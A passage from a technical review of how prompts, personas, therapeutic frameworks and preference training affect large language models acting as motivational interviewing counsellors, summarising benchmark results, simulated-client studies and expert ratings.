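That result shows what a good prompt can do turn by turn, but little about default behaviour. The clients could not really resist, because their lines were fixed in advance and did not change in response to the model. The model also never saw its own earlier replies. In a further test on 34 real clinical sessions, the three best models far outscored the psychiatrist on complex reflections (about 96% against 39%), but their median replies were 27 to 46 words long, compared with the psychiatrist's 7.

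Two other teams built simulated clients that do react. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Chinese counselling conversations, rewritten to include resistance, so that it would resist when a counsellor touched a sore point. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 provoked resistance at rates of 40% to 45%, but the simulator also resisted 38% of the time when given the counsellors' lines from the team's dataset. Most of the resistance may therefore come from the simulator. The ratings are more informative: professional counsellors scored the models' handling of resistance as middling, between 1.8 and 2.0 out of 3.

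The simulated clients in Qin, Zhao and colleagues' *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) resist when a counsellor confirms their negative beliefs. With these clients, general-purpose models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 moved towards explaining psychology and asking for information. Qin and colleagues call this avoidance and argue that an automatic judge gave it high scores.

However, their standard comes from cognitive behavioural therapy, where they count confrontation among the useful ways to handle resistance. MI counsellors should avoid confrontation. The shift to explanation is more worrying, since a client who has just objected seldom wants a lesson. It is unclear whether these general-purpose models handled resistance badly, because the practitioners who rated counselling quality saw only specialised systems.

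The newer models may push less openly than the small ones, but none of these tests compared a bare prompt with an MI prompt on the same large model. Chen and colleagues made that comparison on a small model.

### One added sentence

They added one sentence to Qwen3-8B's neutral prompt, telling the model to roll with the client's resistance, to "reflect their position and honor their autonomy without arguing", and to keep the session's direction open. A judge model then saw the replies with and without the sentence, in random order, and chose which better honoured the client's autonomy and, separately, which better kept the goal alive. The win rate is the share of the 142 test cases in which the reply with the added sentence won, with ties counted as half, so 0.50 means no difference.

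The prompt with the added sentence had a win rate of 0.81 on attunement and 0.45 on persistence, where the 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.53 includes parity. That one sentence made the model much more attuned, with little or no measurable loss of persistence.

### Training against confrontation

A developer with access to the model's weights could try to train the habit away. Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for teaching a model to favour one kind of answer over another. Each training example has a conversation, a good reply and a rejected reply. The method compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self, and minimises this quantity for each example:

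loss = −log σ( β × [ log(good reply: new probability ÷ old) − log(rejected reply: new probability ÷ old) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its original version. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used. Over many examples, the model becomes more likely to write replies like the good ones and less likely to write ones like those rejected.

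The good replies in Chen and colleagues' examples were high on both scales. What varied was the rejected reply, which could be a confrontation, a capitulation or an even mix of the two across the set. The results for Qwen3-8B, with 95% intervals, were:

| Change to the model | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One added sentence, no training | 0.45 (0.37–0.53) | 0.81 (0.74–0.87) |
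| Training against confrontation | 0.40 (0.35–0.45) | 0.61 (0.56–0.65) |
| Training against capitulation | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 0.53 (0.45–0.62) |
| Training against both | 0.42 (0.34–0.51) | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) |

Training against confrontation improved attunement less than the added sentence did, and it clearly reduced persistence. The moves that push a client also keep the conversation on the topic. Training removed many of these moves without adding much in their place. The share of replies containing phrases such as "you should" fell from 31% to 22%, while the share with typical reflecting phrases rose only from 42% to 44%.

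Persistence fell in all nine runs, three on each of the three models. The gain in attunement was less consistent. It was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B (0.55) and absent on Qwen2.5-7B (0.51), although Qwen2.5-7B confronted clients most to begin with. Lowering β to 0.05, which let Qwen3-8B move further from the original model, made both effects larger, with persistence at 0.26 and attunement at 0.73. Fine-tuning on only the good replies, without rejected ones, also reduced persistence (0.35) and left attunement about the same.

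Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimisation reduces persistence, not attunement itself. The attunement figures support prompting, but the persistence figures are less decisive. With the added sentence, the model lost 77 of the persistence comparisons and won 62, so a modest drop in persistence is quite possible. The interval for training is narrower partly because it pools three runs, and one of those runs, at 0.43, had an interval that included parity too. They tried the sentence on only one of the three models.

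A win rate measures how often a reply was better, but not by how much. On the judge's 0-to-3 scale, training against confrontation raised Qwen3-8B's average attunement from 2.25 to 2.39 and left its persistence at 2.92. A client might not notice the difference in a single reply.

### Why penalising capitulation did nothing

Qwen3-8B capitulated about as much after training against capitulation as before. This is because the training loss depends on ratios of probabilities, so halving the probability of a reply the model would almost never write lowers the loss as much as halving the probability of a common one. The model can therefore lower its loss by making rare replies rarer, while its actual output stays the same.

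Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they used only scripted failures, written by another model, as the rejected replies. Qwen3-8B learned to prefer the good reply in nearly 80% of the training pairs, but its own replies did not change until the rejected replies included its own mistakes. It makes sense that the model would need to train on its own mistakes, but the evidence is less convincing. The win rates reported for the scripted failures (0.48 and 0.54) are identical to those of a pilot run that, according to the paper, failed because the training update was too small. If this was the same run, either the scripted failures or the small update could explain why the model's replies did not change.

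The other two models gave in so rarely that Chen and colleagues could collect only 20 training pairs for one and 47 for the other, too few for a fair test. On Llama-3.1-8B, persistence even fell slightly, to 0.43.

They recommend penalising both failures at once. When they tried this with an even mix of examples, the result fell between the two one-sided versions and did not avoid the trade-off, perhaps because half of the examples penalised something the model seldom did.

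### A softer reply that gives up the point

One test case shows the loss of persistence. A client said they didn't drink a lot of beers in a row, only five or six over a whole evening. The original Qwen3-8B answered that five or six in an evening can still be binge drinking, and asked how the client felt about that. After training against confrontation, the model agreed that the client had a good point and added, "It's about how the drinking happens rather than the total amount."

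The original reply corrects the client, which is the righting reflex. The trained reply is more pleasant but wrong, because it endorses the client's reason for not worrying. An MI counsellor might have said, "Spread over an evening it doesn't feel like much, and something about your drinking still brought you here."

The judge lowered the persistence score only from 3 to 2, which still counts as high. Its instructions require a 0 for a reply that validates a client's harmful reasoning as simply correct. This is one more reason to trust the judge's comparisons over its individual scores. The test also included only one reply per conversation, so it does not establish whether the trained model would have returned to the subject of drinking later.

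## The counsellor persona and its behavioural rules

"Persona" covers two kinds of text in a prompt. One is a role label, such as "You are a skilled motivational interviewing counsellor", which names an occupation and leaves the model to infer how such a person behaves. The other is a set of behavioural rules, such as "Do not try to provide advice without permission", which would mean the same without a role label. Developers can use either alone, but MI prompts tend to contain both, so it is hard to tell which is responsible when the counselling improves.

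A persona's label and behavioural rules can together change a model's behaviour greatly. In the simulated sessions that Zhu and colleagues ran, MIBot and the confrontational counsellor MINA used the same model, GPT-5.2, with different prompts. MINA's label is "a novice smoking cessation counsellor with no training in Motivational Interviewing". Its rules tell it to ask closed questions, make fear-based statements and apply more pressure whenever the client hesitates. MINA argued with clients constantly, while MIBot almost never did. Because the prompts differed in both label and rules, the comparison can't separate their effects.

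### From three lines to thirteen

MIBot v6.3A has the best-documented prompt of this kind. Ali and colleagues began with a three-line prompt containing the role label, an instruction to help smokers resolve their ambivalence using MI skills, and the client's name with a request for a greeting. Everything else about MI had to come from GPT-4o's training.

Mahmood (2025), one of MIBot's developers, explains in the thesis *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot for Moving Smokers* that the team used a single prompt because it was the simplest design to test. If it worked well, they would not need to switch between several prompts or add a component to choose a strategy at each turn. Other copies of GPT-4o monitored the conversation, but all the counsellor's lines came from that one prompt.

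The team then improved the prompt in a loop:

1. The chatbot talked to test clients. Some were copies of GPT-4o playing smokers, and others were researchers playing smokers.
2. Engineers and MI clinicians read the transcripts and discussed the faults at a meeting every two weeks.
3. They changed the prompt to correct a fault, then ran several more conversations to see whether the change had worked.

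One of the simulated smokers works 60 hours a week, has just missed a promotion, and has a wife and a doctor who both want them to quit. The model playing this smoker is instructed to go along with the counsellor's requests, except for trying anything new or quitting now, so that it doesn't give in too easily. This client is a good test of whether the chatbot plans too early, but it can never become ready to quit, so it can't test whether the chatbot notices readiness. Mahmood says the simulated smokers had varying attitudes towards quitting, so others may have tested this.

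These were the five main faults and the changes that the team made in response:

| Fault in the transcripts | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Replies as long as paragraphs, which could overwhelm the client | "Keep your responses short. Do not talk more than your client." |
| Language that some clients might find difficult | Avoid complex terms, and adapt to the client's background and level of understanding |
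| Assumptions about how much the client smoked | "You don't know anything about the client's nicotine use yet." |
| Turning to smoking before building any rapport | Open with a greeting and friendly conversation, then lead gradually to smoking |
| Planning before the client was ready | Wait for signs of readiness, then summarise and ask permission to plan |

Planning took up the most space, with five of the final thirteen lines. They list signs that a client may be ready: more change talk, less sustain talk, mention of concrete steps, imagining life after the change, and questions about how to change. When the client seems ready, the model should ask whether there is anything else to discuss, then summarise, then ask permission to start planning. If the client becomes defensive or hesitant, the model should go back to evoking, or even to engaging.

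The smoker who says "I know I should quit" is using change talk, but one such remark doesn't show an increase. "How do people get through a shift without one?" would be a better sign. To follow the planning rules, the model has to judge how the client's language has shifted since the start of the conversation, without a running count. The length rule is much easier to follow because the model only has to compare its reply with the client's last few messages.

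The remaining rules, which are not tied to any of the five faults, tell the model to try to give complex reflections, to show empathy, and not to advise without permission. Another bans openings such as "It sounds like" and "It feels like", presumably because a chatbot that starts every reflection the same way soon sounds mechanical.

### Rules without an ablation

Ali and colleagues describe the process as informal, and they stopped when the team was satisfied with the conversations. They do not report how often each fault occurred before and after a change, or an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to see what gets worse. The table therefore gives the team's reason for adding each rule, but not how much it helped. The rules' effects may also have overlapped. For example, a chatbot that keeps its replies short has less room for jargon.

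Rules can also have side effects. Real smokers who later rated MIBot gave it low marks for helping them make a plan. Ali and colleagues suggest that the model may lack collaboration skills, but the low marks could also be due to the five lines of the prompt that tell it to be careful about planning.

This method also corrects only the faults that someone notices. With Evoke-Sim's clients, MIBot dwelt on barriers to quitting and gave too little attention to reasons to quit. Its conversations averaged 33.5 turns, compared with 18.5 for MI-Evoke. MIBot's prompt includes an instruction to explore ambivalence slowly, but no rule about moving on from barriers to reasons.

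The closest thing to an ablation of such a prompt comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a more directive treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. *ODRA* (2026) describes a system that generates synthetic CBT sessions. The researchers removed the general rules, "should not" rules, calibration rules and example exchanges from its therapist prompt, one component at a time. The scores for behavioural alignment hardly changed. The full prompt gave the most balanced results on a standard rating scale for cognitive therapy, but the version without examples did about as well.

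This could mean that the model would have behaved the same way without any of the rules. It could also mean that the remaining parts made up for the missing one, as they might in MIBot's prompt, where several lines discourage early planning. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have to remove all the rules at once rather than one part at a time.

### Dr. Anderson, an earlier GPT-4 counsellor

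*Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling* (Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues, 2024) describes a forerunner of MIBot's design, an animated alcohol counsellor called Dr. Anderson. Dr. Anderson speaks lines written by GPT-4 aloud, and the client types replies.

Only the opening of the prompt assigns the role, giving the model a name and describing it as a skilled counsellor. The prompt then sets out the situation and the goal: a doctor has referred the client for alcohol misuse, and the session should end with a concrete step to reduce drinking within the next week. The rules of conduct require the model to build rapport first, keep each reply under 150 characters and the session under 15 minutes, never mention MI to the client, and add a code word to end the session. A summary of MI principles and a set of facts about alcohol follow as reference text. The model may use the facts to correct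 misconceptions or make personal suggestions.

To compare the model with human counsellors, Steenstra and colleagues took 12 good MI sessions about alcohol from the AnnoMI collection. At each of the counsellor's turns, they gave GPT-4 the conversation up to that point and had it write a reply. Two researchers checked that they agreed on the MITI codes, and one then coded the remaining transcripts.

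| | Human counsellors | GPT-4 as Dr. Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| MI-adherent | 96% | 94% |
| R:Q | 1.87 | 1.86 |
| Complex reflections | 52% | 63% |

"MI-adherent" is a narrower measure here than the MISC's percentage of MI-consistent utterances. It compares affirming, seeking collaboration and emphasising autonomy with persuading without permission and confronting, and leaves out reflections and questions.

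The model did about as well as the humans, but in conversations that a skilled human had set up. As in Jha and colleagues' test, it never had to continue a conversation from its own earlier replies. It also had a growing transcript of good MI to imitate, which may have worked much like few-shot examples.

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra act as therapists, either continuing real therapy transcripts or leading whole sessions with simulated clients. These newer models used a markedly different mix of techniques in the two settings, so Dr. Anderson's near-identical R:Q may owe much to the human counsellors in the transcripts.

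Steenstra and colleagues also showed single replies to 40 members of the public, who rated the model's replies higher than the human counsellors' (5.5 against 4.4 out of 7). The human replies were transcribed speech, with fillers such as "you know", and some raters found them unprofessional or lacking in confidence. Speech often reads worse than it sounds, so this comparison favoured the model.

For whole conversations, eight people with professional experience of MI played clients with drinking problems. Their ratings were well above the midpoint of both questionnaires, which Steenstra and colleagues had chosen as the threshold because the literature offered none. The interviews were more revealing. The experts praised the agent for asking permission and rolling with resistance, but they had three complaints about its MI, and the prompt offers a plausible explanation for at least two of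 them:

- **The agent assumed that the client had a drinking problem**, even when the client did not think so. The prompt says that a doctor referred the client for alcohol misuse.
- **It ended the session as soon as the client agreed to a small change**, without helping to plan it. The prompt sets a concrete step as the goal and tells the model how to end the conversation, but includes nothing about what to do in between.
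- **It relied too much on complex reflections.** One expert said that when every reflection is complex, the client may feel that the counsellor isn't really listening.

MIBot's prompt handles the first two situations better because it tells the model to assume nothing about the client's nicotine use, and to summarise and ask permission before planning. It may handle the third worse, since it explicitly asks for complex reflections. Almost all of MIBot's reflections to Evoke-Sim's clients were complex, compared with 63% of Dr. Anderson's, though MIBot ran on a newer model there.

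Even a precise rule, such as the 150-character limit, can be followed loosely. In one transcript, a client offered to go back to one drink a night instead of two. The model's 154-character reply praised the idea, added a general remark about small changes and asked whether the client would be comfortable with that. The human counsellor had said, "Okay. Try to cut back a bit and see how that goes."

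### What an expert label changes

Neither project tested the role label by itself. Researchers outside MI have done so, mostly with questions that have a right answer.

Studies of expert personas report mixed effects on accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave nine open models labels such as "You are an expert in biology" on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Accuracy improved or showed no significant change in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of label. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

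Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions rather than recalling facts. Their models and persona wording differed from those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. In MI, a loss of a few points in factual recall would matter mainly when a client asks for information, such as how nicotine patches work, because most of the time the counsellor works with facts the client has just supplied.

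Irrelevant details can reduce accuracy more than the label itself. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models a name or a favourite colour, and accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure overstates the typical risk, because they reported only the most harmful of twelve names or six colours for each task. Still, it is a reason to be wary of giving a counsellor a biography irrelevant to the counselling. Dr. Anderson's name may be harmless, but nobody has compared the agent with a nameless version.

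The effects on style are closer to what matters in counselling. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open questions to GPT-4o mini, with and without expert roles. The 38 roles included an addiction counsellor and a clinical psychologist. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities:

| | No role | One-line expert label | Detailed role chosen for the question |
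|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Average of all six scores | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The average barely changed because the answers gained depth but lost clarity. The detailed roles also made them longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. This is partly because Xiao and colleagues wrote those roles to encourage professional terminology, but clarity fell even with the one-line label. Detailed roles did slightly better than no role on psychology questions (4.45 against 4.39), where the judge may have rewarded caution and structure.

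Long replies and difficult language were two of the five faults that MIBot's clinicians had to correct with later rules. Calling the model "skilled" may have contributed to both. This is speculative, since models also tend to be wordy without any label, and answering a single question differs from replying in a counselling session.

A label can also change a model's decisions. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Paradox* with prompts that differed only in one sentence, "You are a" followed by a role. Five medical models had to decide whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. Labels for an emergency doctor or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points on primary care cases. The labels may have led models to treat more cases as emergencies, whatever the patient's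 condition.

If role labels work similarly in counselling, a label from the wrong setting could do harm. "Smoking cessation specialist", for example, might suit a client who wants a quitting plan but lead the model to advise an undecided client too early, though no one seems to have tested this.

Adjectives had less predictable effects than occupations. Abdullahi and colleagues told the models to act as either a bold or a cautious emergency doctor. One model classed more cases as emergencies when told to be cautious (72%, against 69% when bold), while others did so when told to be bold. "Cautious" may be ambiguous, since a cautious doctor could send more people to hospital to be safe or hesitate to call a case an emergency. "Warm" and "skilled" are also ambiguous, so a developer who wants short replies or fewer questions would do better to ask for them directly.

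### Whether the label or the rules do the work

The model's training data very likely includes MI manuals, textbooks and sample sessions, so calling the model a "motivational interviewing counsellor" should make replies like the ones in that material more probable. MIBot's first prompt relied on this, and it seems to have worked reasonably well. The five main faults the clinicians found concerned length, vocabulary, assumptions and timing, not a failure to reflect or a habit of arguing with the client.

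That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ali and colleagues listed only the most important improvements. The rules about complex reflections and unrequested advice may have been added to fix other faults. The three-line prompt also did more than assign a role. Its second line told the model to use MI skills, an instruction that a developer could give without a persona.

Two experiments described earlier come closer to isolating the effect of a single rule, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. In BOLT, adding one instruction nearly halved GPT-4's problem-solving, but some of the other models did not follow such instructions. Chen and colleagues' sentence about rolling with resistance made Qwen3-8B much more attuned to the client.

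*StoryMI* (2026), which describes a system for writing practice therapy dialogues, gives a similar example. When the researchers removed the MI codes that specify what the therapist should do, GPT-5-nano's therapist moved towards directive problem-solving. With the codes, it reflected the client's anger and exhaustion after an argument, but by the second turn it was asking for "one small step" to try next time. The codes specified the right kind of utterance but did not prevent it from coming too early, a fault that MIBot's team used five lines to address.

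Hu and colleagues gave models a "safety monitor" persona and measured how often the models refused harmful requests. On one test, the shortest version of the persona raised refusals by 8.9 percentage points and the longest by 17.7, so the label may have produced about half of the gain and the added detail the rest. This is only a rough guide to MI, which is a very different behaviour. Developers train models heavily to refuse harmful requests, and a persona only has to strengthen that tendency. MI requires a model to hold back the advice it would normally give, so a short label may achieve less.

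Some evidence also suggests that models handle unusual combinations of traits badly. Mahmood describes a 2024 experiment by Liu and others in which models played people whose opinions did not fit the stereotype of their group, such as a liberal who supports a conservative policy. The models were nearly 10% harder to steer towards these personas and tended to fall back on the stereotype. An MI counsellor is also slightly unusual, because they have expertise but avoid acting like an expert. A model that falls back on a more familiar kind of expert will give the client advice.

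Describing good behaviour in a prompt is not always enough. Baldo and colleagues gave three models a system prompt developed with clinicians, but the models still asked questions far more often than human therapists did. Adding definitions of ten therapeutic "moves", such as inquiry, interpretation and goal setting, to the prompt had little effect. When the researchers instead made the moves available as tools that the model called before replying, the gap between the models and the human therapists roughly halved.

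The transcripts came mainly from CBT and related therapies, so matching them would not necessarily mean better MI. The five psychologists who labelled the transcripts also barely agreed on the move closest to MI, supporting the client's own reasons for change (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). The result is still relevant to prompt writing because a list of definitions describes what therapists can do, whereas most of MIBot's added lines are instructions about what to do, what to avoid or when to wait.

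A direct test for MI would need four prompts: the label alone, the rules alone, both, and neither. Zhu and colleagues have released Evoke-Sim's code and its 83 client profiles, so the test would not be expensive to run. Until someone runs it, the evidence favours the rules for controlling specific habits, and a short label is easy to add and probably does little harm. However, a rule such as "Try to provide complex reflections" relies on the model having learned in training what a complex reflection is. GPT-4o evidently had, but a developer working with a small open model may have to put the definition in the prompt.

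## Therapeutic frameworks written into the prompt

Developers can add a therapeutic framework to a prompt's persona and few rules, so that the model depends less on what it learned about MI in training. These frameworks range from a few lines to several pages, but most draw on four kinds of text: definitions of MI skills, prohibitions, a sequence of stages, and instructions to reason about the client before replying.

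### Four ways to put theory into a prompt

Three research prompts supply good examples. Jha and colleagues wrote the longest, for their benchmark of ten models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, derived theirs from statistical predictors of session quality. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, set a fixed order of topics. Shortened and paraphrased, the relevant parts read like this:

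| Kind of text | Extract | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An affirmation finds a value in what the client has said and links it to their ability to change | Jha and colleagues |
| Prohibition | Don't advise without permission, avoid words like "need" and "must", and say little about health risks | Huang and colleagues |
| Stages | Discuss the present concern, then the future the client wants, past attempts, resources and next steps. Reflect twice before each question | Kiuchi and colleagues |
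| Reasoning | Work out which stage the conversation has reached and whether it is going well. Draft a reply and consider how it would help | Jha and colleagues |

Definitions of therapeutic moves may change little on their own, because a definition of affirmation doesn't specify whether to offer one to a smoker who has just mentioned a cigarette break. When Baldo and colleagues added ten definitions to a prompt, the average gap between the models' mix of moves and the human therapists' narrowed only from 7.8 to 7.3 percentage points. The rest of the prompt may have counteracted the definitions. It included instructions to do one thing per turn and dig into specifics, and it allowed a turn to consist of only a question, all of which encourage the heavy questioning that the researchers observed.

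Prohibitions are easier to apply because the model can check them against a single reply. But they don't specify what to do instead, so a model told not to advise a smoker could just ask another question.

Stages help with timing, but a model that follows them in a fixed order can move on to next steps whether or not the client is ready, as scripted chatbots do. Jha and colleagues avoid this by describing MI's four tasks as a progression that is not always linear. They instruct the model to return to engaging if the conversation turns confrontational.

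Reasoning instructions are a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. *MIThinker* (2026) includes a basic counsellor prompt and versions with instructions to reason step by step or to choose a strategy. The model needs somewhere to write these steps. Jha and colleagues ask for a draft and a reflection on it, but forbid any output except the counsellor's line. Gemini 2.5 Pro can comply because it reasons in hidden text first, but Gemma 3 writes its answer straight away and has nowhere to put the draft. Some developers solve this by running the reasoning as a separate step.

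### Rules derived from predictors of quality

Most developers choose the contents of a framework from manuals and clinical judgement. Huang and colleagues tried to find out from data which behaviours matter. They began with AnnoMI's 133 sessions, each labelled as high or low quality, and worked in four steps:

1. Because the collection has few poor sessions, they had GPT-4 write more dialogues, for a total of 598.
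2. They counted the therapist's advice, reflections and other behaviours in each dialogue. They also ran a program that counts words by psychological category, such as health or perception.
3. They trained several classifiers to predict the quality label from these counts. The best, a support vector machine, was right 96% of the time.
4. They ranked the predictors using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features behind it, and kept the 17 that worked best together.

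Unrequested advice was by far the strongest predictor, and it lowered predicted quality. Complex and simple reflections both raised it, each with about a third of the weight of advice. These results agree with MI theory. Apostrophes and commas also lowered predicted quality, but this is harder to take seriously as advice to a counsellor. The researchers interpreted them as signs of casual speech and long pauses, but punctuation may reflect the transcriber's habits more than the counsellor's speech, and the explanation about pauses doesn't apply to a chatbot.

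The team nevertheless turned all 17 predictors into instructions and merged them with their original prompt as a chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-4 then wrote replies under each prompt, and the classifier judged their quality:

| | Share judged high quality |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4, customised prompt | 47% |
| Human therapists | 53% |

The customised prompt closed more than half of the gap, but there are three reasons to discount this result. The same predictors shaped both the prompt and the grader, so the prompt in effect gave GPT-4 the grading criteria. The researchers call their measure "user-perceived quality", but no client rated GPT-4's replies. The human figure is also a poor benchmark, because AnnoMI consists mostly of good sessions and the team had added dialogues to balance it. A share near one half therefore probably reflects the balancing more than the therapists'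 skill.

The changes in individual behaviours are more useful to someone writing a prompt. The table gives each change in standard deviations:

| Behaviour | What the prompt asked for | Change from plain to customised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested advice | Less | −0.26 |
| Apostrophes | Fewer | −0.73 |
| Simple reflections | More | +0.09 |
| Complex reflections | More | −0.14 |
| Words such as "need" | Fewer | +0.26 |
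| Words about health | Fewer | +0.22 |
| Commas | Fewer | +1.73 |

Most importantly, GPT-4 gave less unrequested advice, but several other behaviours got worse. Naming a forbidden word may make a model more likely to use it. The word counts are also crude, since even a good open question for the smoker, such as "What would you need to keep if you quit?", contains a word that the researchers treat as directive.

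In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 with the plain prompt used simple reflections less than the human therapists did (by 0.22 standard deviations) and complex reflections more (by 0.17). The customised prompt reduced the shortfall in simple reflections to 0.13 and brought complex reflections level with the therapists'. Huang and colleagues argue that a counsellor who uses too few simple reflections can miss details of the client's work and personal life, seem less empathic and meet more resistance.

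### The NIMHANS benchmark

At NIMHANS, a psychiatric hospital and research institute in Bengaluru, India, Jha and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a long theoretical prompt. Their prompt explains the attitudes behind MI, its four tasks and the OARS skills. It also lists signs that a session is going well, such as growing change talk. They tested it on three proprietary and seven open models.

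The models wrote the counsellor's lines for two sets of sessions. The first has 96 written sessions that the team adapted from training videos and memories of real clients. A psychiatrist rewrote their counsellor's lines as well as she could, with no time limit. The second has 34 recorded sessions that a psychiatrist held with 30 patients, mostly about alcohol or opioids. In both sets, the models saw the human counsellor's earlier lines instead of their own, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the prompt keeps working over a whole conversation.

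Two coders, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, scored the results with the MITI without being told who had written the lines. They agreed well on the global scores and on reflections, but poorly on the rarer code for seeking collaboration (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). The blinding was imperfect. The psychiatrist had also rewritten the human lines in the written set and may have recognised them. In the clinical set, the models' replies were much longer than the human ones, which could have shown the coders which were which.

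In the written sessions, eight of the ten models reached at least the MITI's "fair" threshold on all four summary measures. The models did worst on the ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q), where only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B had a median above 2. All ten models received the same prompt, so differences like this come from the models. The psychiatrist affirmed clients, sought collaboration and emphasised autonomy more often than any model did.

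The team then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B and Grok 3, the three best performers, on the clinical sessions:

| | Psychiatrist | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 39% | 96–99% |
| R:Q | 1.2 | 2.8–8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27–46 |

In an overall ranking that penalised long replies, Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7. The psychiatrist, who had to respond on the spot, just missed the "fair" threshold for complex reflections.

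Jha and colleagues also asked two other psychiatrists to guess whether a human or a model had written the counsellor's lines. The psychiatrists were right 56% of the time. They knew models had written two-thirds of the transcripts, so they could have scored 67% by answering "model" every time. They answered "model" for 57% of Gemini's transcripts, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the models from the humans.

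That test used the written sessions, where the human lines were polished prose, typically about 20 words long, so it does not show that psychiatrists would mistake the models for a colleague in a real session. When one counsellor says "Okay" and the other replies with 45 words, length alone would probably reveal which one was the model.

### What the framework contributed

The benchmark shows that models with a detailed MI prompt can write replies that score well. It can't show how much the prompt helped, because no model did the task without the framework, and Jha and colleagues do not report scores for simpler drafts of the prompt. The models may have learned enough about MI in training to do nearly as well with one line of instruction. They also had the human counsellor's earlier lines to imitate.

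The team did write one contrasting prompt, which kept the same layout but described the counsellor as an expert who should confront and persuade. They used it with Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 15 deliberately bad sessions for training and testing the coders. A model will evidently adopt a very different style if given a different framework, as the confrontational counsellor MINA also showed. But this contrast doesn't show how three pages of theory compare with a short request for MI, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to write them.

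Jha and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation by Oster and others, in which GPT-4o with a simple prompt averaged only 2.5 on the MITI's technical score and 2.7 on its relational score. They suggest that the simpler prompt may partly explain these low scores. However, GPT-4o also had to hold 45-minute conversations with actors, which is much harder than replacing single lines in someone else's session.

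Kiuchi and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They had GPT-4 Turbo counsel simulated clients in Japanese about problems at work, once with a minimal role instruction and once with the structured prompt from the table of extracts. Each version held one session of ten exchanges with each of six clients. Fifteen counselling experts then rated the sessions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them:

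| | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Softening sustain talk | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Partnership | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Empathy | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Overall quality | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The structured prompt scored about a point higher on everything except softening sustain talk, where the difference could be due to chance. The clients seldom resisted, so there was little sustain talk to soften. This is the best available evidence that a framework improves MI when the model stays the same. However, it comes from twelve sessions with a model from early 2024, and individual experts agreed poorly in their ratings. A newer model might do better without the framework and so gain less from it. The comparison also tested the whole structure at once, so the gain could come from the order of topics, the rule about reflections, or both.

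Kiuchi and colleagues had four recent models judge the same transcripts. All four rated the structured prompt higher on partnership and empathy, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash also rated it higher on overall quality. GPT-5.5 gave the minimal-prompt sessions 4.6 overall and the structured ones 4.1, and Claude Fable 5 gave them 4.4 and 4.0. The judges' explanations often cited a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick planning as strengths. A developer who relied on the overall score from GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 would have rejected the prompt that the experts preferred.

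### Good counselling or compliance with the manual

A model can satisfy an instruction about reflections without counselling well. The structured Japanese prompt required two reflections before every question, the first adding a new nuance and the second a further layer of meaning. GPT-4 Turbo often produced two paraphrases instead, and the experts found its reflections of emotion shallow. Kiuchi and colleagues think this is because the prompt gave little detail about which hidden meanings to look for. They recommend naming these in the prompt, for example unspoken feelings, personal values and competing motives.

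By contrast, the models at NIMHANS added meaning to almost everything. In one clinical session, a patient whose father drank heavily said that he had neither smoked nor drunk until he graduated, and that he was "more into sports". The psychiatrist said, "Okay." All three models described this as a conscious or intentional choice to live differently. That is a reasonable guess, and useful if he agrees. But his next line in the recording, about playing hockey and badminton, followed the psychiatrist's "Okay", so nobody knows whether he would have accepted the models' interpretation.

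A MITI coder would count the models' replies as complex reflections but give no credit for "Okay". Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a simple "yeah" can be more natural and helpful, and that the models' lead over the psychiatrist may be an artefact of the measurement. Their prompt probably contributed to that lead too, because it instructed the models that reflections should "add something to the discussion". This is close to the definition of a complex reflection and leaves little room for simple ones.

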